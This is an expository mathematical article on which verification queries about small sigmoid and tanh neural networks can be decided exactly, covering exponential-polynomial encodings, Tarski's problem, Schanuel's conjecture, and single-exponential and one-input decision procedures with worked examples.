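# Which queries about small sigmoid and tanh networks exact exponential-polynomial procedures can decide

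## How a question about a sigmoid network becomes a formula with exponentials

Neural network verification means proving or refuting a statement about all the outputs a network can produce on some set of inputs. The usual example is robustness, which requires every image within a small distance of a particular photograph to receive the same label as the photograph. Testing can find a counterexample but cannot rule one out, because the set of inputs is infinite. For networks that use the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), verification is NP-complete, which means it is hard in the worst case but always solvable by a finite search. For networks that use the older smooth functions, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, no known procedure provably stops with the right answer on every question unless an unproved conjecture in number theory holds. Procedures do exist for narrower classes of question.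 Writing the question as a formula shows that the difficulty comes from the exponential function inside the sigmoid.

### Neurons, layers and queries

A neuron takes some numbers v₁, …, vₙ, forms the sum t = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ + b, and applies a fixed activation function to t. The coefficients wᵢ are its weights and b is its bias. Neurons that read the same numbers side by side make up a layer, and a hidden layer is one that sits between the inputs and the output layer. The output layer usually forms the weighted sum and stops there. The two activation functions that matter here are

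σ(t) = e^t / (e^t + 1)  and  tanh(t) = (e^t − e^(−t)) / (e^t + e^(−t)).

The function tanh, which rises from −1 to 1, is a stretched and shifted copy of the sigmoid σ, which rises from 0 to 1. Multiplying the top and bottom of tanh(t) = (e^t − e^(−t))/(e^t + e^(−t)) by e^t gives (e^(2t) − 1)/(e^(2t) + 1), which equals 2σ(2t) − 1. A tanh neuron is therefore a sigmoid neuron with doubled weights and bias, and the next layer doubles its output and subtracts 1. These changes keep rational weights and biases rational and leave the number of layers the same, so a result about sigmoid networks carries over to tanh networks.

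Weights and biases must be rational for the question to make sense as a task for a computer. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) defines networks over the real numbers and then restricts the weights to rationals for this reason. The restriction has little practical effect, since a weight stored in floating point is a binary fraction and therefore rational. The formulas below describe a network that computes with exact real numbers, so they ignore the rounding errors of the machine that runs it.

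A query asks whether some input in a given set makes the network's output satisfy a given property. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, write this as "is there an x in Init with N(x) in Acc?", where N is the network and Init and Acc are regions described by linear inequalities with rational coefficients. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, uses the same format. In a robustness query, Init is a box around the data point and Acc is the region of wrong decisions. If the answer is "yes", a counterexample exists; otherwise the network is robust on that box. A classifier with ten labels needs nine such queries, one for each rival label.

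Many other properties can be expressed as the same kind of query. Two networks are equivalent if no input makes their outputs differ, so the query covers both networks together. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, treats fairness in a loan decision similarly, by looking for two applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender but get different decisions. Some properties, such as "for every output y there is an input x that produces it", cannot be expressed as a single query of this kind because they put a "for all" in front of a "there is".

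### Writing one network as a sentence

Take a network with two inputs x₁ and x₂, one hidden layer of two sigmoid neurons, and one output:

h₁ = σ(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = σ(x₁ − x₂),  y = h₁ − h₂.

The query is whether some input with both coordinates between 0 and 1 gives y ≥ 1/2. To turn it into a formula, introduce a variable for every weighted sum and every neuron output, and write down what the network requires of them:

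- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- t₁ = x₁ + x₂ and t₂ = x₁ − x₂
- (e^(t₁) + 1)·h₁ = e^(t₁) and (e^(t₂) + 1)·h₂ = e^(t₂)
- h₁ − h₂ ≥ 1/2

The answer to the query is "yes" exactly when the sentence "there are real numbers x₁, x₂, t₁, t₂, h₁, h₂ that satisfy all of these" is true. The third line expresses the sigmoid without division, so the only operations left are addition, multiplication and exponentials. Since e^t + 1 is never zero, the equation (e^t + 1)·h = e^t has exactly one solution for each t, namely h = σ(t). Isac, Zohar and colleagues encode a four-layer toy network this way in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), and credit an earlier paper by Ivanov and colleagues with a similar technique. For a tanh neuron, the line becomes (e^(2t) + 1)·h = e^(2t) − 1. A ReLU neuron needs no exponential, since its line becomes "either t > 0 and h = t, or t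 ≤ 0 and h = 0".

With a single hidden layer the extra variables can go again. Substitute the fractions for h₁ and h₂ into h₁ − h₂ ≥ 1/2, multiply through by the denominators, which are positive, and collect terms. What remains is

e^(x₁+x₂) − 3e^(x₁−x₂) − e^(2x₁) − 1 ≥ 0.

The left side is an exponential polynomial, meaning a polynomial in real variables and their exponentials. The query is whether it is nonnegative somewhere on the unit square.

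For this network, school calculus gives the answer. The output grows with x₂, and along the edge x₂ = 1 it falls as x₁ grows, so its maximum is at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, where it equals 2σ(1) − 1 = (e − 1)/(e + 1), about 0.462. So the query is false with threshold 1/2 and true with threshold 0.46. A decision procedure has to reach such answers mechanically for every formula in its class, without a person to notice that the output is monotone.

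A second hidden layer adds lines of the same form. If a new neuron takes h₁ + h₂ as input, its line contains e^(h₁+h₂), so h₁, itself defined by an exponential, now appears inside another. Substituting the fractions no longer simplifies the formula, because it leaves exponentials of quotients of exponentials. The sentence is still well formed, and its length grows only in proportion to the number of weights and neurons, so queries remain easy to write down.

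### Tarski's theorem and Tarski's question

Without the exponential, the question of decidability would already be settled. Alfred Tarski proved that the theory of the real field is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine the truth of any sentence built from polynomials with rational coefficients, the signs = and <, the logical connectives, and "there is" and "for all" over the real numbers. His method was quantifier elimination, which rewrites a formula as an equivalent one without "there is" or "for all". For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0. Eliminating the quantifiers one at a time removes every variable from a sentence, leaving only comparisons between rational numbers.

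In the same work, published in 1951, Tarski asked whether the result survives when the language also contains the exponential function. The history since then is the subject of the introduction to Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), *On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field*. Quantifier elimination does not survive, because of a counterexample that goes back to Osgood. Wilkie proved in 1996 that something weaker does: every formula with exponentials is equivalent to one with a single block of "there is" in front. He also obtained a strong finiteness property. Any set of real numbers that such a formula defines is a finite union of intervals, single points included. The output of a sigmoid network along a line therefore cannot cross a threshold infinitely often, as a sine wave would. (With the sine function in the language, the theory is undecidable.)

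Good behaviour of this sort does not provide an algorithm. Angus Macintyre and Wilkie gave one, also in 1996, that decides the theory of the real numbers with the exponential function if Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers. Their argument centres on a test for whether an exponential polynomial has a real zero.

Berarducci and Gallinaro reach the same conclusion by a different route. Assuming the conjecture, they prove that every true sentence about the real exponential field follows from a short list of axioms. These are the axioms of an ordered field, the existence of a least upper bound for every bounded non-empty set that a formula can define, and the requirement that the exponential function is its own derivative and equals 1 at 0. To decide a sentence, the procedure lists all proofs from these axioms until one proves the sentence or its negation. The axioms are all true of the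 real numbers, so any answer the procedure gives is correct even if the conjecture is false. The conjecture is needed only to guarantee that the procedure gives an answer. Such a procedure is called conditional. A procedure is unconditional if known theorems guarantee that it stops with the right answer.

Macintyre and Wilkie showed that decidability of the whole theory is equivalent to a weak form of Schanuel's conjecture. A positive solution to Tarski's problem would therefore also prove a statement about transcendental numbers, so there is little hope for an algorithm that avoids number theory altogether.

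### Why transcendental numbers come into it

A number is algebraic if it solves some polynomial equation with rational coefficients, not all of them zero, and transcendental otherwise. By Lindemann's theorem, from the nineteenth century, e^a is transcendental for every nonzero algebraic number a. So e^(1/2), about 1.6487, is transcendental. It follows that σ(1/2), about 0.62246, is irrational, because if it equaled a rational number r, then e^(1/2) would equal r/(1 − r), which is also rational.

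Suppose a query comes down to whether σ(1/2) is at least 0.6225. A computer can settle this by calculating σ(1/2) to more and more digits until its error bound excludes 0.6225. The calculation would never end if the two numbers were equal, but Lindemann's theorem rules out equality, so it is certain to end. Numerical approximation handles strict inequalities well. The difficulty in deciding formulas with exponentials is nearly always a possible equality, which no number of digits can confirm.

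Schanuel's conjecture extends this kind of guarantee to several exponentials at once. The conjecture is that if n numbers are linearly independent over the rationals (no combination of them with rational coefficients is zero unless every coefficient is zero), then at least n of the numbers and their exponentials, taken together, are algebraically independent (no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients vanishes on them). *Revisiting the Conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, 2026) states it for complex numbers, but the decidability results need only the real case. For n = 1 and an algebraic number, the conjecture is Lindemann's theorem.

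Two sigmoid neurons in a row can produce a number that Lindemann's theorem does not cover. If the first neuron receives the input 1 and passes its output to the second, the result is σ(σ(1)), about 0.6750. This value depends on e^(σ(1)), about 2.0773, whose exponent σ(1) = e/(e + 1) is itself transcendental, so Lindemann's theorem does not apply. The numbers 1 and σ(1) are linearly independent over the rationals because σ(1) is irrational. If Schanuel's conjecture holds, at least two of the four numbers 1, σ(1), e and e^(σ(1)) are therefore algebraically independent. Since 1 is rational and σ(1) is a fraction in e, those two must be e and e^(σ(1)). Under the conjecture, then, σ(σ(1)) is irrational, and a comparison with any rational threshold must end. Wurm notes more generally that, for activations similar to the exponential, even finding the largest output of a network at one known input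 might be as hard as Tarski's problem.

Schanuel's conjecture was still open in November 2026, as far as the literature shows. D'Aquino and Eterović, writing in that month, prove their main theorem only by assuming it, and Berarducci and Gallinaro do the same in a June version of their paper. Tarski's question, whether the real exponential field is decidable, also appears to be open. Bollig's lecture notes of April 2026 give its status as unknown, and *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) still lists decidability as a conjecture. Bournez and colleagues write in November that exact verification of tanh networks depends on contested hypotheses, and they turn to a version with a tolerance, which is NP-complete.

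### Whether network queries are as hard as the general problem

Because every query translates into a sentence with exponentials, a decision procedure for those sentences would decide every query. This leaves open whether network queries are much easier than such sentences in general. Isac and colleagues proved that verification of networks with the activations ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU is decidable if and only if the theory of the real numbers with the exponential function is decidable. NLReLU is a less common activation, equal to ln(1 + x) for positive x and to 0 otherwise.

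To prove the reverse direction, they have to express arbitrary exponential formulas through networks with fixed rational weights. Such a network can multiply an unknown by a constant but cannot multiply two unknowns. The way around this is the logarithm, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b turns products into sums. A query can also run a neuron backwards, by asking for an a with σ(a) = x, so the inverse functions are available:

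σ⁻¹(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x)  and  2·tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x).

For x between 0 and 1, subtracting the second from the first leaves ln x − ln(1 + x), and adding NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x) then gives ln x. At x = 1/2 the three contributions are 0, −1.0986 and 0.4055, which sum to −0.6931, or ln(1/2). For x ≥ 1 the logarithm is NLReLU(x − 1). The logarithm in turn gives multiplication and the function e^(1/(1+x²)). Macintyre and Wilkie had already shown that a decision procedure for the real field with this one function yields a procedure for the full exponential.

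This proof needs NLReLU. Without it, the construction gets only as far as ln x − ln(1 + x). Tanh does not help, because it is a rescaled sigmoid. Isac and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on NLReLU and name a version without it as a goal for future work. Bollig's notes, three years later, present the same theorem with the same four activations. The theorem therefore does not show that deciding all queries about sigmoid-only networks is as hard as Tarski's problem, although it may be.

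*Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) shows that training with the sigmoid is equivalent to deciding existential sentences with exponentials, using only sigmoid and identity neurons, without NLReLU. This does not supply the missing result for verification, where the weights are fixed numbers. In training, the weights are unknowns, and the network multiplies them by the outputs of earlier neurons, which depend on other weights, so the problem already contains products of unknowns.

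Even a full equivalence for the whole class of queries would leave open how hard any particular kind of query is. The sentences that come from small networks have a restricted form, with rational coefficients and, in the first hidden layer, exponents that are linear in the inputs. If a network has only one input or only one hidden layer, few genuinely different exponentials occur. A general problem that is open, or even undecidable, can have large decidable parts. The remaining question is which queries about sigmoid and tanh networks can be decided by a procedure that provably stops, with a proof that doesn't depend on a conjecture.

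## How a formula with one exponential is decided, shown on a single neuron

A network with one sigmoid neuron leads to formulas with one exponential, which can be decided by a procedure that relies on no unproven conjecture. Achatz, McCallum and Weispfenning (2008) published the procedure in *Deciding polynomial-exponential problems* and programmed it in the computer logic system REDLOG. It removes every variable that occurs only in polynomials, which leaves a question about one real variable t and its exponential e^t. It answers that question by locating the roots of finitely many functions of t. Lindemann's theorem guarantees that each step ends.

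### The sentences the procedure covers

The procedure covers the single-exponential fragment, which consists of sentences that begin with all their quantifiers and in which only the outermost quantified variable occurs inside the exponential function. An example is "there is a t such that, for every y, y² + t·y + e^t > 0". If we treat e^t as another unknown, the part about y is an ordinary statement about a quadratic, and it holds exactly when t² − 4e^t < 0. Since t = 0 satisfies this inequality, the sentence is true.

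The formula may have any number of inner variables, quantified by "there is" and "for all" in any order. It may multiply these variables by t and by e^t, but they may not appear in an exponent. If the outermost quantifier is "for all", the procedure decides the negation, which begins with "there is".

*Deciding Linear-Transcendental Problems* (Weispfenning, 2000) gives an earlier procedure that handles inner variables that occur only linearly. It also allows integer variables and returns sample solutions. *Deciding polynomial-transcendental problems* (McCallum and Weispfenning, 2012) extends the 2008 procedure to the logarithm and the inverse tangent, and shows how to transform sentences with hyperbolic functions such as tanh into a form it covers. A 2006 report by McCallum and Weispfenning with the same title had called the approach cylindrical analytic decomposition, after cylindrical algebraic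 decomposition, a standard elimination method for polynomials. According to *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti), the method works for any function that is analytic and "strongly transcendental", which roughly means that a number and the function's value at it are both algebraic only at exceptional points. For the exponential function, the only such point is 0, by Lindemann's theorem.

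### Putting a neuron into this form

Take a neuron with inputs x₁, …, xₙ, rational weights and a rational bias, and a query that restricts the inputs and the output by polynomial inequalities. The neuron can have hundreds of inputs, but it applies the sigmoid to only one number, the weighted sum t = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. The query therefore says that there is a t, and there are x₁, …, xₙ, such that

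- t = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,
- the inputs lie in the given set, and
- the property holds with e^t/(e^t + 1) in place of the output.

Multiplying out the denominators, as before, leaves polynomials with integer coefficients in t, e^t and the inputs. Every quantifier is "there is", so t can be placed outermost. No other variable occurs in an exponent. Every query about a single sigmoid neuron at a single input is therefore in the fragment, and the procedure decides it unconditionally. This follows from the 2008 theorem by a short derivation. For sentences with one exponential of a polynomial in several variables, Barbagallo, Jeronimo and Sabia (2019), in *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions*, also introduce a variable for the exponent and eliminate all the others.

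The variable t has to include the bias. If the outermost variable were w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ without the bias, the exponential would split into e^b times the exponential of that variable. But the procedure works with integer coefficients, and e^b is transcendental for every rational b other than 0. Such constants are unavoidable when several neurons with different biases receive the same input.

A single sigmoid neuron is a logistic regression model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. The derivation therefore covers a widely used type of model, although a simpler method is enough for many questions about it.

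### Eliminating the inputs

Consider the neuron σ(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs between 0 and 1. The query is whether its output can reach (1 + x₁)/2, so the threshold moves with the first input. Set t = x₁ − x₂ and write u for e^t. Then x₂ = x₁ − t, and the two inputs lie in the unit square when 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and t ≤ x₁ ≤ t + 1. The condition on the output is

u/(u + 1) ≥ (1 + x₁)/2,  which rearranges to  x₁ ≤ (u − 1)/(u + 1).

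For a given t, a suitable x₁ exists exactly when each of its lower bounds is at most each of its upper bounds. The lower bounds are 0 and t, and the upper bounds are 1, t + 1 and (u − 1)/(u + 1). Two of the six comparisons, 0 ≤ 1 and t ≤ t + 1, always hold. The others are t ≥ −1, t ≤ 1, u ≥ 1 and t·(u + 1) ≤ u − 1. Since u is e^t, the condition u ≥ 1 means t ≥ 0, which makes t ≥ −1 superfluous. The last condition already forces t below 1, because (u − 1)/(u + 1) is always less than 1. What remains is

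t ≥ 0  and  t·e^t + t − e^t + 1 ≤ 0.

The formula no longer contains the inputs. Comparing bounds in pairs is enough here because x₁ occurs only linearly. When inputs occur in squares or products, Tarski's quantifier elimination and its faster successors can eliminate them, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of inputs.

The left side of the second inequality equals 0 at t = 0. Its derivative is 1 + t·e^t, which is at least 1 for every t ≥ 0, so the left side is positive for every t > 0. Only t = 0 satisfies both conditions. Then u = 1, the upper bound (u − 1)/(u + 1) is 0, and x₁ and x₂ must both be 0. At that corner the output is σ(0) = 1/2, which equals (1 + 0)/2. The answer to the query is "yes", with (0, 0) as the only witness.

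Equivalently, the calculation proves that σ(x₁ − x₂) is at most (1 + x₁)/2 everywhere on the square. This property is tight, meaning that it is true but holds with equality at some input, so it has no safety margin.

### Finding the roots

In that example the sign of the derivative was obvious. The general procedure has to find the roots of any function f(t) = F(t, e^t), where F is a polynomial with integer coefficients. Tripling the weights of the neuron gives an example with more to find. For σ(3x₁ − 3x₂) and the same threshold, t is 3(x₁ − x₂), the lower bound on x₁ becomes t/3, and elimination leaves t ≥ 0 together with f(t) ≤ 0, where

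f(t) = (t − 3)·e^t + t + 3.

Chen and Ge (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems*, describe the root-finding step of the 2012 procedure as a combination of Rolle's theorem, Lindemann's theorem and a technique called pseudo-differentiation. By Rolle's theorem, a function's derivative has a root between any two roots of the function. The roots of the derivative therefore divide the line into pieces on which the function only rises or only falls, so each piece holds at most one root. Repeatedly differentiating a polynomial eventually gives a constant, and one can then find the roots of each earlier derivative in turn, back to the polynomial itself. This doesn't work with an exponential term, because the derivative of e^t is e^t and differentiation never removes it.

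Pseudo-differentiation gets round this by dividing. Differentiating f lowers the degree of the part that contains no exponential. Once that part is a constant, the next derivative removes it, and every remaining term has a factor e^t. Dividing by e^t changes no sign and no root, since e^t is always positive, and it lowers the highest power of e^t by one. In the example the chain is

- f(t) = (t − 3)·e^t + t + 3
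- f₁(t) = (t − 2)·e^t + 1
- f₂(t) = t − 1
- f₃(t) = 1

where f₁ is the ordinary derivative of f, and f₂ is the derivative of f₁, namely (t − 1)·e^t, divided by e^t. If F has degree d, then by a bound in Barbagallo and colleagues the chain reaches a constant after at most d(d + 1) steps. Here d is 2, so the bound is 6, and the chain takes 3.

The procedure now works upwards. The root of f₂ is 1, so f₁ falls until t = 1 and rises afterwards. Far to the left f₁ is close to 1, at t = 1 it is 1 − e, about −1.72, and far to the right it is large, so it has one root on each side of 1. Bisection puts these roots near −1.146 and 1.841. So f rises to about 0.54 at the first, falls to about −2.46 at the second, and then rises again. Far to the left f is negative, because t + 3 dominates, and far to the right it is positive. It therefore has exactly three roots, at about −2.576, 0 and 2.576.

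The roots cut the line into four open intervals, and f keeps one sign on each, so testing the three roots and one rational number from each interval decides the query. The number t = 1 lies between the second and third roots, and f(1) = 4 − 2e, about −1.44, so the query is true. One witness is x₁ = 2/5, x₂ = 1/15, where the output σ(1), about 0.731, exceeds the threshold 0.7. With the smaller weights, the output could reach the threshold only at a corner, but here it exceeds the threshold on a whole region of inputs. If a formula contains several functions, the procedure collects the roots of all of them. None of the functions changes sign between neighbouring roots, so the formula has one truth value throughout each interval.

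### Why the procedure always stops

Like any numerical approximation, bisection cannot confirm an exact equality. The procedure has to decide such equalities when it checks whether f vanishes at a root of f₁, whether two functions in the formula share a root, or whether a function is zero at a sample point. Chen and Ge prove the required facts for functions with several exponentials, assuming Schanuel's conjecture. With one exponential, the same argument needs only Lindemann's theorem.

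Let P(t, u) and Q(t, u) be polynomials with integer coefficients and no common factor, and suppose that both are zero at t = a, u = e^a. Euclid's algorithm, applied to P and Q as polynomials in u, produces polynomials A and B with

A·P + B·Q = r(t),

where r is a nonzero polynomial that does not contain u. At t = a, u = e^a the left side is zero, so r(a) = 0 and a is algebraic. The same argument with t and u exchanged gives a nonzero polynomial in u alone that vanishes at e^a, so e^a is algebraic too. By Lindemann's theorem this is possible only if a = 0.

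Two polynomials without a common factor therefore share no root, except perhaps 0. The exception occurs in the elimination for σ(x₁ − x₂), which produced the polynomials u − 1 and (t − 1)·u + t + 1. Subtracting t − 1 times the first from the second leaves 2t, so 0 is the only root they can share, and both vanish there.

To use this fact, the procedure first factors every polynomial into irreducibles, which is a finite calculation. Different irreducible factors share no nonzero root, so narrowing the intervals around their roots eventually separates them. A rational sample point q other than 0 is the root of the polynomial t − q. By the same argument, a function can vanish at q only if t − q is one of its factors, which we can check from the factorization.

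The last step is to rule out double roots, which bisection cannot detect because the function touches zero without changing sign. For an irreducible P, the derivative of f(t) = P(t, e^t) is also a polynomial in t and e^t, with degrees no higher than those of P. If P divides that polynomial, the quotient must be a constant c, so f′ = c·f. Then f is a multiple of e^(ct) and has no roots. If P does not divide it, the two polynomials have no common factor, so f and f′ cannot both be zero except at t = 0. Every nonzero root is therefore simple, so f changes sign there and bisection finds it.

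The point 0 needs no approximation because e^0 = 1, so f and all its derivatives have integer values there. The procedure calculates these values in turn until one is nonzero, which determines the sign of f on both sides of 0. The derivatives are needed, for example, for the neuron σ(2x₁ − 2x₂) with the same threshold, whose function is (t − 2)·e^t + t + 2. The function and its first two derivatives are 0 at t = 0, and the third derivative is 1, so 0 is a triple root. Barbagallo and colleagues use a general bound on the multiplicity of roots, and for this function the bound is exactly 3. The first derivative, (t − 1)·e^t + 1, has its minimum at 0 and is positive everywhere else, so the function is increasing and has no other root. As with the smaller weights, the only witness is (0, 0).

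The proof that two functions cannot share a root fails when there is a second, independent exponential. A common root then gives one polynomial relation among the remaining quantities, so a number and its exponential no longer both have to be algebraic.

### Counting roots with Sturm sequences

The proof that the procedure stops does not bound its running time. Lindemann's theorem guarantees that certain numbers differ from zero but not by how much, and the closer they are to zero, the more digits the procedure needs. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti write that no complexity bound is known for the procedure. Barbagallo and colleagues trace the problem to the procedure's reliance on bisection, which they replace with a method that counts roots.

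The method goes back to Sturm, who in the nineteenth century showed how to count the real roots of a polynomial in an interval. His procedure builds a short sequence of polynomials by repeated division, starting from the polynomial and its derivative, and counts the sign changes along the sequence at each end of the interval. The difference between the two counts is the number of roots. Barbagallo and colleagues extend this to functions F(x, φ(x)), where F is a polynomial with integer coefficients and φ is a fixed function whose derivative is a polynomial in x and φ(x). The exponential function qualifies because it is its own derivative.

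The sigmoid also belongs to it, since σ′ = σ·(1 − σ), and so does tanh, whose derivative is 1 − tanh². A single-neuron query can therefore keep the sigmoid as it is, without rewriting it as a fraction of exponentials. For the neuron σ(3x₁ − 3x₂), elimination then gives t ≥ 0 and k(t) ≥ 0, where

k(t) = 6σ(t) − 3 − t.

This function has the same roots as f but has degree 1 in t and σ(t), whereas f has degree 2 in t and e^t. With s standing for σ(t), the derivative of k is 6(s − s²) − 1. Dividing this by 6s − 3 − t, as polynomials in s, leaves the remainder

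r(t) = (3 − t²)/6.

The derivative of k therefore equals r at any root of k. The pair (k, r) works as a Sturm sequence on every interval where r has no root. The roots of r are −√3 and √3, and the inputs keep t between −3 and 3, so there are three intervals to examine.

| Interval for t | Signs of k and r near the left end | Signs of k and r near the right end | Roots of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −√3 | +, − | −, − | 1 |
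| −√3 to √3 | −, + | +, + | 1 |
| √3 to 3 | +, − | −, − | 1 |

In each interval, the signs differ at the left end and agree at the right end, so the number of sign changes drops from 1 to 0 and there is one root. Since k is not zero at −3, −√3, √3 or 3, the total is three, as before. Only the values of k at these four algebraic numbers matter, for example k(√3) = 6σ(√3) − 3 − √3, which is about 0.366.

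The number of roots is usually not enough to decide a formula, because the formula imposes further conditions. Sturm's method can also compute a Tarski query (unrelated to queries about networks), which for two functions p and q is the number of roots of p where q is positive minus the number where q is negative. Computing it with 1, q and q² in the place of q gives three linear equations for the numbers of roots where q is positive, negative and zero. To cover the points between roots, Barbagallo and colleagues multiply all the functions in the formula together and examine the roots of the product's derivative. By Rolle's theorem, at least one of these lies between any two neighbouring roots of the product. After also checking the ends of the range, they know every combination of signs that the functions can take, and the formula is true for some t exactly when one of these combinations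 satisfies it.

For a formula Ψ of length |Ψ| with s functions of degree at most d, the number of steps is at most of the order of

s·δ·(sd + δ)¹³·log³(sd + δ) + δ·(sd + δ)⁴·|Ψ|,

where δ bounds the degree of the polynomial that expresses the derivative of φ. For the sigmoid δ is 2. This bound is polynomial, but it assumes an oracle, meaning a subroutine that supplies at no cost the sign of any function in the class at any algebraic number. For exponentials, Barbagallo and colleagues replace the oracle with an actual algorithm from their earlier work. The bound then becomes

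(2dH)^(O(s⁷d⁶)) + O(s⁴d⁴·|Ψ|),

where H is the largest coefficient in absolute value. The same algorithm can stand in for the oracle when φ is the sigmoid. Multiplying a polynomial in a and σ(a) by a high enough power of e^a + 1 turns it into a polynomial in a and e^a with the same sign.

Most of the computation in the second bound thus goes into finding signs. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti explain that finding the sign of a quantity requires a known number T such that the quantity is either exactly zero or larger than 1/T in absolute value. An approximation with an error below 1/(2T) then shows which is the case. Number theory provides such values of T for expressions in e^a, but they are enormous.

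For a query with n inputs whose formula contains one exponential, Barbagallo and colleagues bound the number of steps by (2dH)^((sd)^(O(n))), including the steps that eliminate the inputs. These are worst-case bounds and a poor guide to how long small queries take. For σ(x₁ − x₂), elimination left two functions of degree at most 2 with coefficients no larger than 1. The bound for that remaining formula is about 4 to the power of some constant times 8,192, although a few lines of calculus are enough to answer the query. The bounds also count each operation on rational numbers as one step, however many digits the numbers have.

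The chain of pseudo-derivatives can also identify roots exactly. At the roots −2.576, 0 and 2.576 of f, the signs of (f₁, f₂, f₃) are (+, −, +), (−, −, +) and (+, +, +), respectively. Each pattern belongs to only one root, so a program can store the pattern instead of a decimal approximation and order the roots by comparing their patterns.

Barbagallo and colleagues prove that the sum of two roots of functions of the form F(t, e^t) need not be a root of any such function. The numbers 1, √2 and ln 2 are all such roots. If ln 2 + 1 and ln 2 + √2 were as well, then e and e^(√2) would both be algebraic over the field generated by ln 2, so some polynomial relation would connect them. The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, which extends Lindemann's theorem to several algebraic exponents, rules this out. This does not affect single-neuron queries, because deciding them requires only comparing roots.

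### Threshold queries and other questions about one neuron

The most common question about a single neuron is whether its output can be at least a fixed number c, and answering it does not require the full procedure. If c is 0 or less, every input in the set meets this condition, and if c is 1 or more, none does. For c between 0 and 1, σ(t) ≥ c is equivalent to t ≥ ln(c/(1 − c)) because the sigmoid is increasing. It is therefore enough to find the largest value M of the weighted sum t over the input set and compare it with ln(c/(1 − c)). When linear inequalities describe the set, finding M is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. When the set is a box, setting each input with a positive weight to its upper limit and each input with a negative weight to its lower limit gives M.

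Suppose the neuron is σ(2x₁ − 3x₂ − 1/2) with both inputs between 0 and 1. The weighted sum is largest at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where M = 3/2. For c = 0.8, ln(c/(1 − c)) is ln 4, about 1.386, which is below M, so the output can reach 0.8. For c = 0.82 it is about 1.516, which is above M, so the output cannot reach 0.82.

Comparing M with the logarithm always ends, for the same reason as comparing σ(1/2) with a rational number. M is rational, like the weights, the bias and the limits, so by Lindemann's theorem M can equal the logarithm only when M is 0 and c is 1/2, which the program checks directly. If the weighted sum has no upper limit on the input set, the neuron reaches every c below 1.

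The full procedure is needed when the property relates the output to the inputs, as the threshold (1 + x₁)/2 does. After elimination, t is then a mixed quantity, occurring both on its own and inside the exponential. The same happens when the question is whether a neuron stays within 0.01 of some polynomial in its inputs.

Adding ReLU neurons to a network adds no exponentials to its formula. Binary classifiers often have many ReLU neurons followed by one sigmoid output neuron, and every query about such a network at a single input is in the single-exponential fragment. For a plain threshold query, the sigmoid again adds almost no difficulty. The main task is to find the largest weighted sum that the ReLU part can produce, which is a standard ReLU verification problem.

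The procedure can also decide some queries that put a "for all" in front of a "there is", such as whether every output y between 0 and 1 comes from some input in the set. It requires the variable in the exponent, t, to be outermost, but in this query y is outermost. Each y between 0 and 1 is σ(t) for exactly one t, so replacing "for all such y" with "for all t" makes t outermost.

Bollig's fairness query about two loan applicants uses the same neuron twice, with weighted sums t and t′. If the lender approves a loan when the output is at least c, the query needs only one exponential, because it compares both sums with the same number λ = ln(c/(1 − c)). The formula can make λ the outermost variable, define it by (1 − c)·e^λ = c, and require t ≥ λ and t′ < λ. Apart from the equation defining λ, the formula is linear, so this query is in the fragment too.

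For example, let the weighted sum be 2x + g/2 − 1, where x is an income score between 0 and 1 and g is 0 or 1 for the sensitive feature, and let the cutoff be c = 0.7. If two applicants both have x = 0.8, the one with g = 0 gets an output of about 0.646 and is rejected, while the one with g = 1 gets about 0.750 and is approved. By contrast, a query about whether the two outputs can differ by more than 0.1 depends on the values of σ(t) and σ(t′), so both exponentials stay in the formula and the single-exponential procedure does not apply directly.

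## Networks with one input, and straight-line slices of larger networks

The single-exponential procedure works for one sigmoid neuron because only one weighted sum appears in an exponential. A second neuron with a different weight adds a second exponential, so the formula no longer has the form the procedure requires. But if the network has a single input and rational weights, both exponentials are powers of a third one, so a change of variable makes many queries about such networks decidable without assuming any conjecture. This also works for a network with hundreds of inputs if the query concerns only the inputs on one straight line.

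### Replacing the input by an exponential

A network with one input x and one hidden layer of k sigmoid neurons computes

N(x) = c₀ + c₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + … + cₖσ(wₖx + bₖ),

where all the coefficients are rational. Let q be a common denominator of the weights w₁, …, wₖ, and set z = e^(x/q). If wᵢ is p/q for an integer p, then e^(wᵢx + bᵢ) equals e^(bᵢ)·z^p. With the weights 1/2 and −1/3, for example, q is 6 and z is e^(x/6), and two typical neurons become

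σ(x/2 + 1) = e·z³/(e·z³ + 1)  and  σ(−x/3) = 1/(z² + 1).

The output N(x) is therefore a quotient of two polynomials in z. As x runs through the real numbers, z takes every positive value exactly once, so the exponential substitution replaces "there is an x" with "there is a z > 0". D'Aquino and Eterović use this substitution to describe the zeros of sums of exponentials whose exponents are all rational multiples of one number, and its use for networks follows by a short derivation. Weights stored in floating point often have large denominators, so the polynomials in z can have very high degree. The calculation may then require a lot of computation, but it still terminates.

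The network N(x) = 2σ(x) − σ(2x) has whole-number weights and no biases, so q is 1 and z is e^x. Suppose the query is whether its output can fall below 1/2 for some x between 0 and 1. Putting everything over a common denominator gives

N(x) − 1/2 = 2z/(1 + z) − z²/(1 + z²) − 1/2 = (z − 1)³ / (2(1 + z)(1 + z²)).

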